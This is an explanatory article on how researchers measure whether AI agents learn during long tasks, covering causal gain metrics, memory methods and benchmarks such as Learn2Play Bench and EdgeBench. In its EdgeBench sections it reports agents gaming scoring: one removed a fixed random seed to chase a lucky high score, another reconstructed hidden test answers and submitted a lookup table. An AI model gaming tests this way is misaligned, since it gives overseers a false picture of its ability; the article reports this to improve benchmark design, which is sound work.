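# Measuring whether AI agents learn within a task over long horizons

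## What within-task learning is, and how it differs from ability

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act in an environment over many steps towards a goal, such as repairing a large program, winning a video game or finding an obscure fact on the web. Some of these tasks now take hours or days, and the agent gains experience along the way, such as which commands failed, what quirks the software has and which moves lost the game. Within-task learning is the improvement that this experience causes during the task, whereas ability is what the same agent can do from a fresh start. The two are easy to confuse because a high score late in a task can come from either.

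The difference matters because an agent starts each job without the local knowledge that an employee builds up over months, such as how a company's code is laid out or which of its figures are unreliable. According to Transformer's news article *Teaching AI to learn*, many researchers see the lack of such learning as a big roadblock to general-purpose AI, and some expect it to limit the length of tasks agents can complete.

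### How an agent carries experience forward

A language model's output depends on the text it receives and on its weights, the billions of numbers that developers adjust during training. Developers normally freeze the weights before release. As Transformer points out, telling a chatbot that it did a good job has no effect on its weights. A typical agent can therefore carry information from one hour to the next only as text, or as files that it can later read.

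The harness, which is the software around the model that supplies tools, stores notes and decides what the model sees at each step, carries information from one step to the next. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes an interface in which the model retains nothing between calls, so the harness has to resend the past actions, tool descriptions and instructions at every turn. The model replies with an action, such as a command to run a test. The harness executes the command, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back. If an early line records that the test failed because a file was missing, the model can use it to avoid the same mistake a hundred steps later, provided the harness still includes that line.

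An agent can quickly fill its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time. In the demonstration in *Context engineering* (He, 2026), an agent reads eight review documents on species that biologists use to study ageing. Each is about 41,000 tokens long (fragments of words, the units in which models process text), for a total of about 329,000. A model's recall of the text in its window gets worse long before the window is full. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces older text with a shorter summary so that a long run can continue. The summary omits information, and He (2026) warns that an omitted detail may turn out to matter later. A less drastic method deletes the bulky results of old tool calls but keeps the record of the calls, since the agent can usually fetch the same document again. A more drastic one, which Anthropic has used for complex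 jobs, clears the window entirely and starts a fresh agent with a structured handover of the current state and the next steps.

Models vary a lot in how much they gain from compaction. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however large its compaction budget was, while Opus 4.5 rose to 68% and Opus 4.6 to 84% with the same set-up. The later models are also better at searching, so better summaries can't explain the whole gap between 43% and 84%. Sonnet 4.5's lack of improvement when given extra room to continue is more telling than that gap.

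Agents can also write notes to files outside the context window and read them back later. If the agent in He's demonstration notes in one session that the killifish is the shortest-lived vertebrate, with a lifespan of four to six months, it doesn't have to work this out again in the next. What the agent writes down matters as much as having somewhere to write it. After 14,000 steps of a Pokémon game, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had got only as far as the second town and had filled 31 files, two of them with nearly the same notes on caterpillar Pokémon. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had three gym badges and ten files, one of which listed lessons from its own failures, such as which opponent to knock out before it could put the team to sleep. The better notes may not be the reason Opus 4.6 got further, since it is a much stronger model in general and Anthropic gives no figure for how far it would have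 got without notes. The same article also reports a comparison that holds the model constant, in which a memory folder raised Sonnet 4.5's score on BrowseComp-Plus, a related search test, from 60.4% to 67.2%.

Code can also store what an agent has learned, though less obviously. An agent that has written a script to convert a strange date format doesn't have to remember the format, because the script still works after every note about dates is gone.

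Weights could also carry experience, if developers let them change during use. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work alongside people, distinguishes weight updates from adaptations of the harness and tests only harness adaptations. Every system goes through the same sequence of tasks with frozen weights and keeps what it has stored in its harness. For example, an agent might rewrite its procedure for using a tool after a failed call, then apply the new procedure in later tasks.

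### Learning as a causal difference

None of these channels guarantees any learning. An agent can take extensive notes without improving, and it can also improve for reasons unrelated to its notes, so a usable definition has to specify what causes the improvement. Within-task learning is improvement caused by experience gained during the run, measured against the same system without that experience. A run is one continuous trial, from a fresh start until someone discards the agent's accumulated state. The comparison needs a no-experience control, which is a matched run with the same model, harness, tools and instructions, in which the experimenter withholds, erases or cuts short the earlier experience.

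Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, turn this into a formula. Their benchmark gives a system a sequence of related problems, or instances, and scores each one. For instance number $t$, the gain is

$$g_t = r_t^{\text{sf}} - r_t^{\text{sl}}$$

where $r_t^{\text{sf}}$ is the score of the system that has kept its history (the "stateful" run) and $r_t^{\text{sl}}$ is the score of the same system on the same instance with no history (the "stateless" run). Whatever makes the instance easy or hard for that system is present in both terms, so it drops out of the difference.

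Three imaginary agents show why the subtraction is necessary. Each works for ten hours on a series of problems, with scores out of 100. Agent A scores 80 in the first hour and 80 in the last. Agent B rises from 30 to 50 because it works out how the environment behaves. Agent C also rises from 30 to 50, but only because the later problems are easier. The fourth column gives the score of a fresh copy of each agent on the last hour's problems.

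| Agent | First hour | Last hour | Fresh copy, last hour's problems | Gain in last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 30 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

B and C have identical scores over time, so their curves can't distinguish them, but the fresh copies can. B's copy scores 30 on the late problems, so experience raised B's score by 20 points, while C's copy scores 50 without any experience.

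A flat curve can mislead as much as a rising one. Suppose the last hour's problems had been harder, and a fresh copy of A had scored 60 on them. A's steady 80 would then hide a gain of 20 points.

In the table, A has learned nothing, but most people would still rather employ it. A's lowest hourly score is 30 points above B's highest. If B kept improving at the same pace until it reached 100, its hourly score would pass A's in the 24th hour, and its total would catch up only in the 57th. A is plainly the better choice for a one-day job, but it might not be for a job of several weeks if B keeps improving, which ten hours of data can't establish. In *Beyond Static Intelligence*, a talk on the benchmark, Asawa (2026) says more generally that gain doesn't replace the score itself, and recommends looking at score, gain and running cost together.

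There is a further complication for strong agents, which have less room to improve. An agent that starts at 80 can gain 20 points at most, while one that starts at 30 can gain 70. Asawa and colleagues therefore also report a normalised gain, which divides the average gain by the distance between the stateless average and the maximum score:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{\text{sf}} - \bar{r}^{\text{sl}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\text{sl}}}$$

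For the last hour alone, B's gain of 20 points out of a possible 70 is a normalised gain of 0.29. If experience had raised A's score from 80 to 90, its gain of 10 points out of a possible 20 would be a normalised gain of 0.5. B would then have the larger raw gain and A the larger normalised gain, so the two measures can rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

If an instance is so easy that even the fresh copy gets full marks, the subtraction gives a gain of zero, whatever the agent has learned. Agents also vary from one run to the next, so a single pair of runs can differ by chance. Asawa and colleagues therefore average five runs of each task, in potentially different orders. A positive gain shows that experience helped, but not how, and researchers disagree over whether improvement that comes only through text in the context window counts as learning.

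### A stricter standard

Some writers on continual learning ask for more than a causal difference. They call an agent a continual learner only if it undergoes persistent updates while in use, and an effective one to the extent that those updates add new knowledge and capabilities efficiently without destroying old ones. Asawa similarly looks for learning that needs little experience, happens during operation and stays stable over long horizons.

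An agent can fit either definition without fitting the other well. Agent B learned within its task even if the experimenter deletes all its notes in the eleventh hour, but by the stricter standard it is a weak case at best, because nothing lasts. How long an update must last is a matter of degree, and a lesson that survives for a months-long project may be persistent enough even if it vanishes afterwards. An agent that rewrites its notes every hour and never benefits from them undergoes persistent updates, but its gain is zero. The stricter standard also covers damage to performance on other tasks, which gain on the current job does not measure. An agent could get better at one company's database and worse at everything else, and a control run on that database would not reveal the decline.

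The causal definition is more practical for experiments because researchers can test it with a few hours of running. It is also the more modest claim, since evidence that an agent improved within a run does not yet show that it acquired a skill it could use elsewhere.

### Three settings for learning

Experiments on within-task learning place agents in quite different situations, and writers often run them together. The control works differently in each.

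In one continuous task, the agent pursues a single goal from start to finish, such as building a program over two days. The typical example the nonprofit evaluator METR gives in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. By contrast, METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could divide the problems among themselves. A continuous task is probably the closest of the three settings to real work, but it is the hardest to control experimentally, because most of the problems in hour 40 exist only because of what the agent did in the previous 39 hours. An experimenter could compare the agent with a fresh copy that takes over the half-built program, but this would understate the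 learning, because the program's code and comments record some of what the agent learned. Comparing the agent with a copy that starts from nothing would overstate the learning, because that copy lacks the finished work as well as the lessons.

Repeated attempts at the same task, called episodes, are easier to compare. For example, the agent plays a game again from the beginning, or submits one solution after another to the same research problem. Because the task stays the same, a rise in scores can't come from easier problems. But an agent's best score after ten attempts will often be higher than after one, even if it learns nothing between them. A fair control therefore gives the same number of attempts to a copy of the agent that can't learn from them. Even a real gain may be very narrow, since an agent that has memorised the way through one maze may be no better at others.

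A sequence of related tasks tests for transfer, a broader kind of learning in which the agent uses something learned on one instance to do better on a different one. Because the instances differ, the agent can benefit from earlier ones only through some hidden regularity they share, such as the naming conventions of a database or the habits of an opponent at poker. A series of unrelated problems doesn't test for this. Asawa gives the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose questions were designed independently, so there is no reason why solving the third should help with the fourth. When the instances do share structure, the control is fairly simple, because the experimenter can reset the agent before each one without throwing away half-finished work.

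The settings can also nest. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), the agent works through a series of tasks, each a loop of machine-learning research in which it forms hypotheses, edits and runs code, produces several solutions and picks one under a fixed budget. Scores can rise within a loop because the agent has tried more solutions, and from one loop to the next because it has carried something over. The experiment therefore separately tracks how the state left by earlier loops changes the agent's starting point, exploration and final result.

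### Time horizon

The best-known measure of how agents perform on long tasks is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced it. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The agent's success rate on individual tasks of that length can be far from 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third,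 never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have grown fast. The 2025 paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best agents now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. For most tasks in the enlarged set, the time a person would take is an estimate.

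A long time horizon is not evidence of within-task learning. An agent may finish a week-long task because it works things out on the way, or because its training already covered nearly everything the task requires. The success rate is the same in both cases. METR also designs its tasks to be self-contained, so its human times fit a new hire or a freelancer better than someone who already knows the project. A task that takes a person a working week also doesn't necessarily give the agent a week of experience. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write in one go what a person would write, test and revise, and they look fewer things up. When an agent works this way, it has fewer mistakes to learn from than a person doing the same task.

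## Comparing early and late performance in the same run

The simplest way to look for learning is to have an agent attempt a task several times and check whether its later scores are higher than its earlier ones. This requires no second copy of the agent, and the curve of scores is easy to read. But the curve can also rise because the later problems are easier, the agent gets lucky near the end, or it deliberately does poorly at the start. A rise is evidence of learning only if the experimenter can rule these out.

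### Learning gain and learning slope

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, measure the change with two simple formulas. Learning gain is the average score in the last $k$ episodes minus the average in the first $k$. For a run of $T$ episodes with scores $y_1, \dots, y_T$,

$$\text{LG} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=T-k+1}^{T} y_t - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k} y_t, \qquad k = \min(3, \lfloor T/2 \rfloor)$$

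so the comparison uses two episodes from each end of a five-episode run and three from each end of a ten-episode run. Learning slope is the slope of the straight line that best fits all the scores:

$$\text{LS} = \frac{\sum_t (t-\bar{t})(y_t-\bar{y})}{\sum_t (t-\bar{t})^2}$$

Suppose an agent scores 20, 30, 45, 50 and 55 over five episodes. Its first two episodes average 25 and its last two 52.5, so its learning gain is 27.5. For the slope, the average episode number is 3 and the average score is 40. The numerator is $(-2)(-20) + (-1)(-10) + 0 + (1)(10) + (2)(15) = 90$ and the denominator is $4+1+0+1+4 = 10$, so the slope is 9 points per episode.

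Neither measure rewards fast learning. An agent that learns everything in the first episode might score 20, 55, 55, 55 and 55. It ends at the same level as the slower agent and has a higher average score (48 compared with 40), but its learning gain is only 17.5 and its slope only 7, because the second of its two early episodes already benefits from what it learned in the first.

Unlike the gain that Asawa and colleagues compute, learning gain uses the agent's own first episodes as the control.

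### Twenty games with unfamiliar rules

An agent that improves at a familiar game may just be recalling what it read in training. Li and colleagues therefore designed 20 new text games with hidden rules, some of which defy common sense. In SynergyCorp, for example, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and working hard doesn't. In Poisoner, the player picks dishes for a king and must infer his tastes from the dishes he accepts. The agent reads a description of the situation, chooses from a list of valid actions and reads the result. The same actions always have the same consequences, and the game calculates the score automatically.

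Ten games repeat the same instance in every episode, while the other ten change the characters, objects or layout but keep the underlying rules. These changes also allowed a separate test of how well lessons carry over. Fifteen games last five episodes, and the five hardest last ten. Each of the five hardest counts three times as much as a shorter game, so the five together make up half of the total score. Every agent plays three runs of each game and starts each run with no memory of the others. Scores are percentages of a reference score, which is the proven optimum in 14 games and an estimate or a partly proven value in the other six.

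Li and colleagues ran eleven models in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness with file and command-line tools. In the table, the best score is the highest within a run, and the average covers all episodes.

| Model in OpenCode | Best score | Average score | Learning gain | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
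| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 | 5.13 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | 52.2 | 19.8 | 5.37 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | 17.1 | 4.24 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58.3 | 39.9 | 10.7 | 2.47 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 | 3.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 | 15.7 | 3.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.2 | 38.2 | 14.7 | 3.66 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 1.83 |

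Every model improved. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored highest and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max improved most, but I would not rely on that contrast.

The two models' learning gains differ by 2.2 points, but each model's gain varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 4. With three runs per game, two equally good learners could easily differ by that much. The broader pattern, that the six highest-scoring models also have the six largest learning gains, is more reliable.

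### Runs with and without memory

To find out how much of the improvement depends on remembering earlier episodes, Li and colleagues compared six methods on three models: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. One method, Naive, keeps no memory between episodes. The table gives each method's learning gain.

| Method | What later episodes receive | Kimi K3 | Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
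| Naive | Nothing | 0.3 | −5.1 | −0.1 |
| Memory | The full record of earlier episodes | 16.9 | 11.4 | 5.9 |
| Reflexion | Short lessons the model writes after each episode | 14.8 | 11.6 | 3.6 |
| ReasoningBank | Reusable reasoning lessons from successes and failures | 8.3 | 12.3 | −0.4 |
| EvoTest | A rewritten prompt and a program that extracts the game state | 1.8 | 9.4 | 7.4 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | Step-by-step routines from successful episodes only | 4.8 | 0.7 | −2.9 |

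Without memory, scores stay flat or fall, which is good evidence that most of the improvement with memory comes from experience. With full records, Kimi K3 improves by 16.9 points and Opus 5 by 11.4. After subtracting each model's change without memory, the gains are nearly equal, at 16.6 for Kimi K3 and 16.5 for Opus 5, each with a standard error of about 3 points. GPT-5 Mini's gain of 6.0 is smaller and less certain.

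Li and colleagues conclude that keeping the full record can work better than distilling it into rules. The evidence is strongest with Kimi K3. With Opus 5, two of the distilling methods have slightly larger learning gains than the full record, as does EvoTest with GPT-5 Mini. Averaged over the three models, the full record's learning gain is only slightly larger than Reflexion's (11.4 versus 10.0), and Reflexion has the higher best score.

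A run of GemForge, a game about combining ingredients into gems, shows how distilling can go wrong. EvoTest tried to fuse jade with opal, got worthless slag and wrote a prompt that banned all fusions of higher-tier gems, including ones it had never tried. Its score stayed at 83 out of 791. An Opus 5 run in OpenCode made much the same mistake even though it had its earlier episodes available. After one failed fusion, it decided never to combine top-tier gems and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points.

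The memoryless runs are not a matched control for the eleven models in OpenCode. The six methods call the model once for every action, whereas OpenCode lets it carry out several actions at once, run calculations and check a plan before acting. GPT-5 Mini's learning gain of 9.2 in OpenCode is larger than with any of the six methods, but it started so poorly there that its average score was 22.3, compared with 30.5 for the memoryless version.

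A method can also raise the average score with little learning gain. EvoTest raised Kimi K3's average score from 31.9 without memory to 48.0, but the learning gain was just 1.8. Either Kimi K3 learned most of what it needed in the first episode, or EvoTest gave it a better start before it had any experience. In Haunted Inn, a game about assigning guests to rooms, Kimi K3 got full marks in the first episode of two of its three runs, when it had no earlier episodes to learn from.

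The best score in a run and best-so-far curves are even less informative about learning. For example, Kimi K3 without memory averaged 31.9 but had a best score of 54.7.

### Other harnesses and human players

Changing the harness had a large effect even with the same model. Moving Opus 5 from OpenCode to Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness, raised its average score from 53.8 to 62.3 and its learning gain from 21.3 to 27.1. Moving GPT-5.6-SOL to OpenAI's Codex raised its average from 41.1 to 54.8 and its learning gain from 14.5 to 22.2. Li and colleagues attribute this to developers training models on their own harnesses and adapting the harnesses to the models. Learning gain therefore reflects both the model and the harness. Claude Code was also cheaper, at about $0.65 per episode against $2.57 for OpenCode with the same model.

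Between 21 and 30 college students played each game without AI tools or code, for pay and a bonus for the highest scores. The best player of each game scored 84.3 on average, slightly above the 81.8 of the strongest agent, Opus 5 in Claude Code. This comparison favours the humans because it uses the best of more than 20 people, picked afterwards for each game, but the agent's average over three runs. Players overall averaged 43.6, lower than ten of the eleven models in OpenCode. Their learning gain was 10.4, close to Gemini 3.7 Flash's.

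The top human players varied their actions from one episode to the next more than the agents did. Li and colleagues compared consecutive episodes of the fixed games using a similarity score that is 1 for identical action sequences and 0 for sequences with nothing in common. The score averaged 0.54 for the top three players of each game and 0.66 for Opus 5 with the six methods. Li and colleagues suggest that people explore more, while agents tend to stick with a strategy that partly works. That is plausible, but the agents' average includes the runs without memory, and an agent that can't remember its last attempt may repeat it for that reason alone.

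Agents did better where a game required long sequences of steps or exact calculation. In Model Auditor, where the player has to predict the outputs of an unknown machine, Opus 5 wrote programs to infer the machine's rules and got full marks.

### Changing difficulty and ceilings

When instances differ between episodes, scores can change a lot without any learning. In Roommates, the player sorts nine tenants into three rooms according to hidden preferences. Opus 5 without memory had a learning gain of −64.3 in all three runs, so the later groups of tenants were evidently much harder for it. With the full record, its learning gain was 11.9, which understates how much it learned, because this is 76.2 points higher than the gain without memory on the same instances.

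Without a control, comparing early and late performance could mislead. In Butterfly, a breeding game, Opus 5.5 had a learning gain of −35.8, but all three models without memory also got worse, by 10.6 to 27.1 points. Harder later instances are therefore a more likely explanation than forgetting.

Even a genuine improvement over changing tasks doesn't show what the agent learned. Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026) argue that existing frameworks can't measure whether or why agents improve across related tasks. Their alternative, LatentGym, is a set of environments in which the experimenter controls the hidden structure that the tasks share.

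An agent that scores near the maximum from the start has little room to show learning. In Plague, where the player has to isolate the carriers of a disease, Opus 5.5 got full marks in the first episode of every run, so its learning gain of −1.7 is not a measure of its ability to learn. Comparing its scores with those of the memoryless version can help. In Patch Reality, a game about diagnosing and repairing faults, Opus 5 averaged 82.5 with the full record and 67.4 without memory, although its learning gain was smaller with the record (4.8 against 9.2). This comparison is of little use in Lost and Found, because Opus 5 averaged 90.3 there without any memory.

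Less extreme ceilings also affect how models rank by improvement. Assuming each model's average score is about halfway between its early and late scores, Opus 5.5 started at around 49.5 and covered 46% of the distance to 100, while Qwen 3.8 Max started at around 38.5 and covered 41%. On this rough estimate, Qwen gained more points, but Opus covered more of the distance it had left.

Wang, Guo and colleagues, in *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?*, chose word-based strategy games for an earlier test partly because scores are slow to reach a ceiling. Cheng (2026), in *PlayCraft*, redesigned games to leave more room for practice. One agent plays a browser game for ten one-minute episodes and reports on each. Another uses the reports to revise the game, so that a beginner should get 10–30% of an expert's score and an intermediate player 50–70%. Cheng then tested fresh player agents at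 three levels of intelligence on the original and revised versions of ten games. The revisions raised the average learning gain by 2.7 points at the lowest level, 14.0 at the middle one and 21.9 at the highest. The agents were no better at learning than before, so learning gain depends heavily on the game, and comparing figures from different benchmarks is close to meaningless.

### Exploration and effort

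A sensible agent may accept low scores in its first few episodes to find out how a game works. Suppose it could score 40 from the start, but spends two episodes testing odd actions and scores 10 in each, then scores 50 in every later episode. Its learning gain is 50 minus 10, or 40, although exploration raised its score only 10 points above the 40 it could already get.

Whether a memoryless copy corrects this depends on how the copy plays and what the experimenter subtracts. If the copy plays for points, it scores 40 in every episode, so its learning gain is zero. Subtracting that gain from the agent's still gives 40, but subtracting the copy's late scores from the agent's late scores gives the right answer, 10. If the copy also explores, it does so in every episode because it can't remember earlier ones. It then scores 10 throughout, and either subtraction gives 40. To measure what the agent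 could have scored from a fresh start, the experimenter has to tell the copy to play for points.

Exploration can also lower later scores. The top human player in Roommates got full marks in the third episode but averaged −4.7 over all five. Reduced effort can lower them too. Model Auditor presents a new machine in every episode, so players need to test each one, but one of the two best players ran 40, 17, 17, 1 and 0 tests over the five episodes, and the other ran 17, 40, 0, 0 and 0. The best player scored 70 in the first episode but averaged only 19.2. Li and colleagues can't say whether the players had become tired, frustrated or overconfident, but whatever the reason, their late scores are a poor guide to what they had learned about testing machines.

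### Noise and regression to the mean

In a five-episode game, learning gain is calculated from only four scores. If random variation gives each score a standard deviation of 20 points, the learning gain of a single run also has a standard deviation of 20, and averaging three runs only reduces it to about 12. The slope is barely more reliable, because over five episodes it also gives no weight to the middle score. In Plague, for example, GPT-6 Astra's learning gain was 33.3, with a standard deviation of 47.3 between runs. Averaging over all 20 games reduces the standard deviation to roughly 2 to 6 points.

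Subtracting a memoryless copy's learning gain adds to this noise. If the two gains are equally uncertain, their difference is about 40% noisier than either one. But the copy shows how far scores drift by chance. On the ten fixed games, where difficulty can't change, Opus 5 without memory still had a learning gain of −4.0, with a standard deviation of 4.8.

Selecting runs by their scores can bias the comparison. If an agent never learns and scores around 50, with some random variation, the ten worst starts out of 100 runs might average 35. Those runs will tend to return to about 50, which looks like a learning gain of 15 but is regression to the mean. Li and colleagues avoid this in their main results by counting every run. Comparing the agent with a memoryless copy would correct for it only if the experimenter selected the copy's runs in the same way.

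The same problem affects claims about recovering from setbacks. After a drop in score, the top human players beat all their earlier scores in the very next episode in 33% of cases, while the agents did so in 22%. Some rebound is likely after any unlucky episode, and the human figure is based on only 39 drops.

### Long contexts

Models recall less from long contexts, so an agent that keeps its history may be at a disadvantage in its late episodes. If lessons add 20 points and the longer context takes away 15, the measured gain is only 5.

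A memoryless copy can't correct for the harm a long context does to performance, because it discards its history and always works with a short context. Comparing the agent with this copy gives the net effect of experience, which is what a user cares about, but an agent that has learned a lot can appear to have learned almost nothing. One way to separate the benefit of learning from the harm of a long context would be to give the copy an equally long record of an unrelated game and measure how far its score falls. None of the six methods in Learn2Play Bench does this. With Opus 5, the full-record method processed about 3.5 million tokens per episode. OpenCode processed 0.54 million and showed almost twice the learning gain, but the two set-ups differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to the extra text.

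## Separating learning from repeated attempts in day-long tasks

In a game of ten episodes, each episode has its own score, so a bad one is visible. In a day-long task, such as speeding up a program, an agent may submit a hundred versions over 12 hours. The user only needs the best one, so researchers tend to plot the best score so far. That curve rises after a lucky submission and stays level after a bad one, so even an agent that learns nothing can produce what looks like a learning curve.

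### Luck in a best-so-far curve

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt and forgets everything between attempts. The chance that it has succeeded at least once after $n$ attempts is $1 - 0.9^n$, which rises from 10% after one attempt to 19% after two, 27% after three and 47% after six, even though the agent gets no better at the task. The best graded score also rises with more attempts. If an agent's scores follow a bell curve around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the best of six attempts will average about 63.

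*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to write a program to play the dungeon game NetHack. The agent deliberately removed a fixed random seed after recognising that more variable results gave it a better chance of one very high score. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484.

One remedy is to look only at the tasks that an agent hasn't yet solved. *VRL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that gives agents a limited number of trials at each task, calculates the success rate at trial $t$ as

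$$h_t = \frac{\text{tasks first solved at trial } t}{\text{tasks still unsolved after trial } t-1}$$

For the forgetful agent above, $h_t$ stays at 10% while the cumulative success rate climbs to 47%. A rising $h_t$ would be a sign of learning, but $h_t$ can fall even if the agent is learning, because the easy tasks tend to be solved first, leaving the harder ones. If half the tasks have a 50% chance of success and the other half 2%, an agent with no memory solves 26% of them on the first attempt and only 18% of the remaining tasks on the second.

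*VRL-Bench* tested an agent running GPT-4o-mini with and without access to its earlier trials and found little difference. On AlfWorld, a set of simulated household chores, the agent eventually solved 74.6% of tasks when it saw none of its earlier trials and 76.1% when it saw all of them. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, the figures were 50% and 49%. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, so the results are weak evidence about whether current agents can learn, but they show that a high cumulative score can come almost entirely from trying again. However, none of the 461 later trials that exactly repeated an earlier sequence of actions succeeded, whereas those with a changed sequence succeeded 19% of the time on AlfWorld and 6% on HotPotQA.

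### The design of EdgeBench

The largest experiment on day-long tasks is EdgeBench, which ByteDance's AI research group, Seed, released in July 2026. It has 134 tasks: 39 in science and machine learning, 36 in software engineering, 19 in optimisation, 19 in professional work such as finance and law, 13 in formal mathematics and eight in games. An agent might rewrite the version-control program git in another programming language, locate the source of a groundwater leak from a few noisy wells, or complete a machine-checked proof. Each task allows at least 12 hours of work. On the tasks for which Zhu and colleagues recorded human experts' time, the experts spent 57.2 hours on average and 320 at most. According to ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* announcement (2026), its experts built more than 90% of the tasks from scratch, which makes it less likely that a model has seen the answers in training.

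The agent works in one sealed software environment, with the task's files and some tests of its own. A separate environment holds the hidden tests. When the agent submits its work, a server copies it into a fresh judging environment, runs the hidden tests and returns feedback such as a pass rate or a list of errors. The agent can keep working while it waits. The harness also scores a snapshot of the agent's files at fixed intervals (every 30 minutes in one published run) without showing the agent the result. These snapshots record progress between submissions and could also show setbacks if plotted on their own, but the main results use the best score so far, which cannot fall.

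Learning is separated from repeated attempts because agents that can submit hundreds of times sometimes learn to exploit the scoring instead of solving the task. In an early version of a task about predicting the flow of fluid around a cylinder, an agent used the error reported for each test case to reconstruct the hidden answers over more than 400 submissions. It then submitted a lookup table and scored a perfect 1.000, while the best submission that modelled the physics scored 0.165. By the causal definition, the agent had learned a great deal from experience, although it had learned nothing about fluids. Comparing it with a fresh copy wouldn't reveal the problem, because the copy would lack the reconstructed answers and the difference in scores would count as gain. Zhu and colleagues revised or excluded the tasks where they found such exploits. A later project, *Avalon-M1* (2026), still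 left out two of the 51 public tasks because of exploits or faulty implementation.

Zhu and colleagues tested five models, with three 12-hour runs of each task. These runs, together with longer runs and further experiments, totaled roughly 38,000 hours of interaction. The table gives the average best-so-far score out of 100.

| Model | 2 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | Rise from 2 to 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
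| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 | 11.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 | 9.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 | 7.7 |

Every model reached more than two-thirds of its final score within two hours. The models used different harnesses and context windows, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the model.

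In one run, GPT-5.5 spent 12 hours reconstructing the first detected gravitational wave from the raw detector data and raised its best score from 42.8 to 67.0. Of its 224 submissions, 27 raised the best score by at least 0.1 points, which is far too many to attribute to luck. If the submissions had been independent draws from the same distribution, the expected number of new records would be $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{224}$, or about six.

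The agent clearly built on its earlier work during the run. The feedback gave separate scores for each part of the reconstruction, and in the fifth hour the agent concentrated on the part with the most weight, the motion of the two black holes. Over seventeen submissions, it raised the score for that part from 64.2 to 89.0 and the total from 52.3 to 59.7. It then kept that part fixed and worked on the waveform from one of the two detectors, raising its score from about 47 to 95. Choosing what to work on from feedback looks like learning, but a simple program that makes random edits and keeps those that raise the score would also set many records, because each edit starts from the best version so far. Zhu and colleagues therefore needed a control to find out how much experience contributes.

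### One long run against six short ones

The control compares two ways for Opus 4.8 to use 12 hours on each of 17 tasks. In the continuous condition, the agent runs once from start to finish and keeps its files, feedback and history. In the restart condition, it makes six independent two-hour attempts, and the experimenter wipes everything between attempts and keeps only the best result. Both conditions benefit from luck, but the agent can build on what happened more than two hours ago only in the continuous condition.

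Zhu and colleagues compare the continuous run with the restarts throughout the 12 hours. At four hours, for example, they compare the continuous run's best score with the best of two restarts. They take the higher score from every possible pair of the six attempts and average these scores, so the result doesn't depend on which two attempts came first. They do the same with the best score from groups of three, four and five. The 12-hour figure needs no averaging because it uses all six attempts.

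At 12 hours, the continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the best of the restarts 36.1, a difference of 6.9 points. Repeated sampling therefore can't explain all of Opus 4.8's performance on these tasks. Something the agent carried over from earlier hours improved its score more than five fresh starts did.

However, the continuous run may have carried over finished work rather than a lesson. An agent that always proves five lemmas an hour would prove 60 in a continuous 12-hour run, but only ten in any two-hour attempt. The continuous run would win by 50 lemmas even though the agent had learned nothing. Many EdgeBench tasks are partly like this, because a large program or a long proof takes time to write even for someone who knows exactly how.

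*Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a study of agents doing long machine-learning projects, found that experience helped partly because the agent already had a finely tuned piece of code, which was easy to describe but hard to reproduce in the time left. A fresh agent with a perfect summary of the lessons would still have lacked that code. The study also found cases where experience hurt, because the agent stuck with an early misjudgement or kept polishing an approach when starting afresh would have led to a better one.

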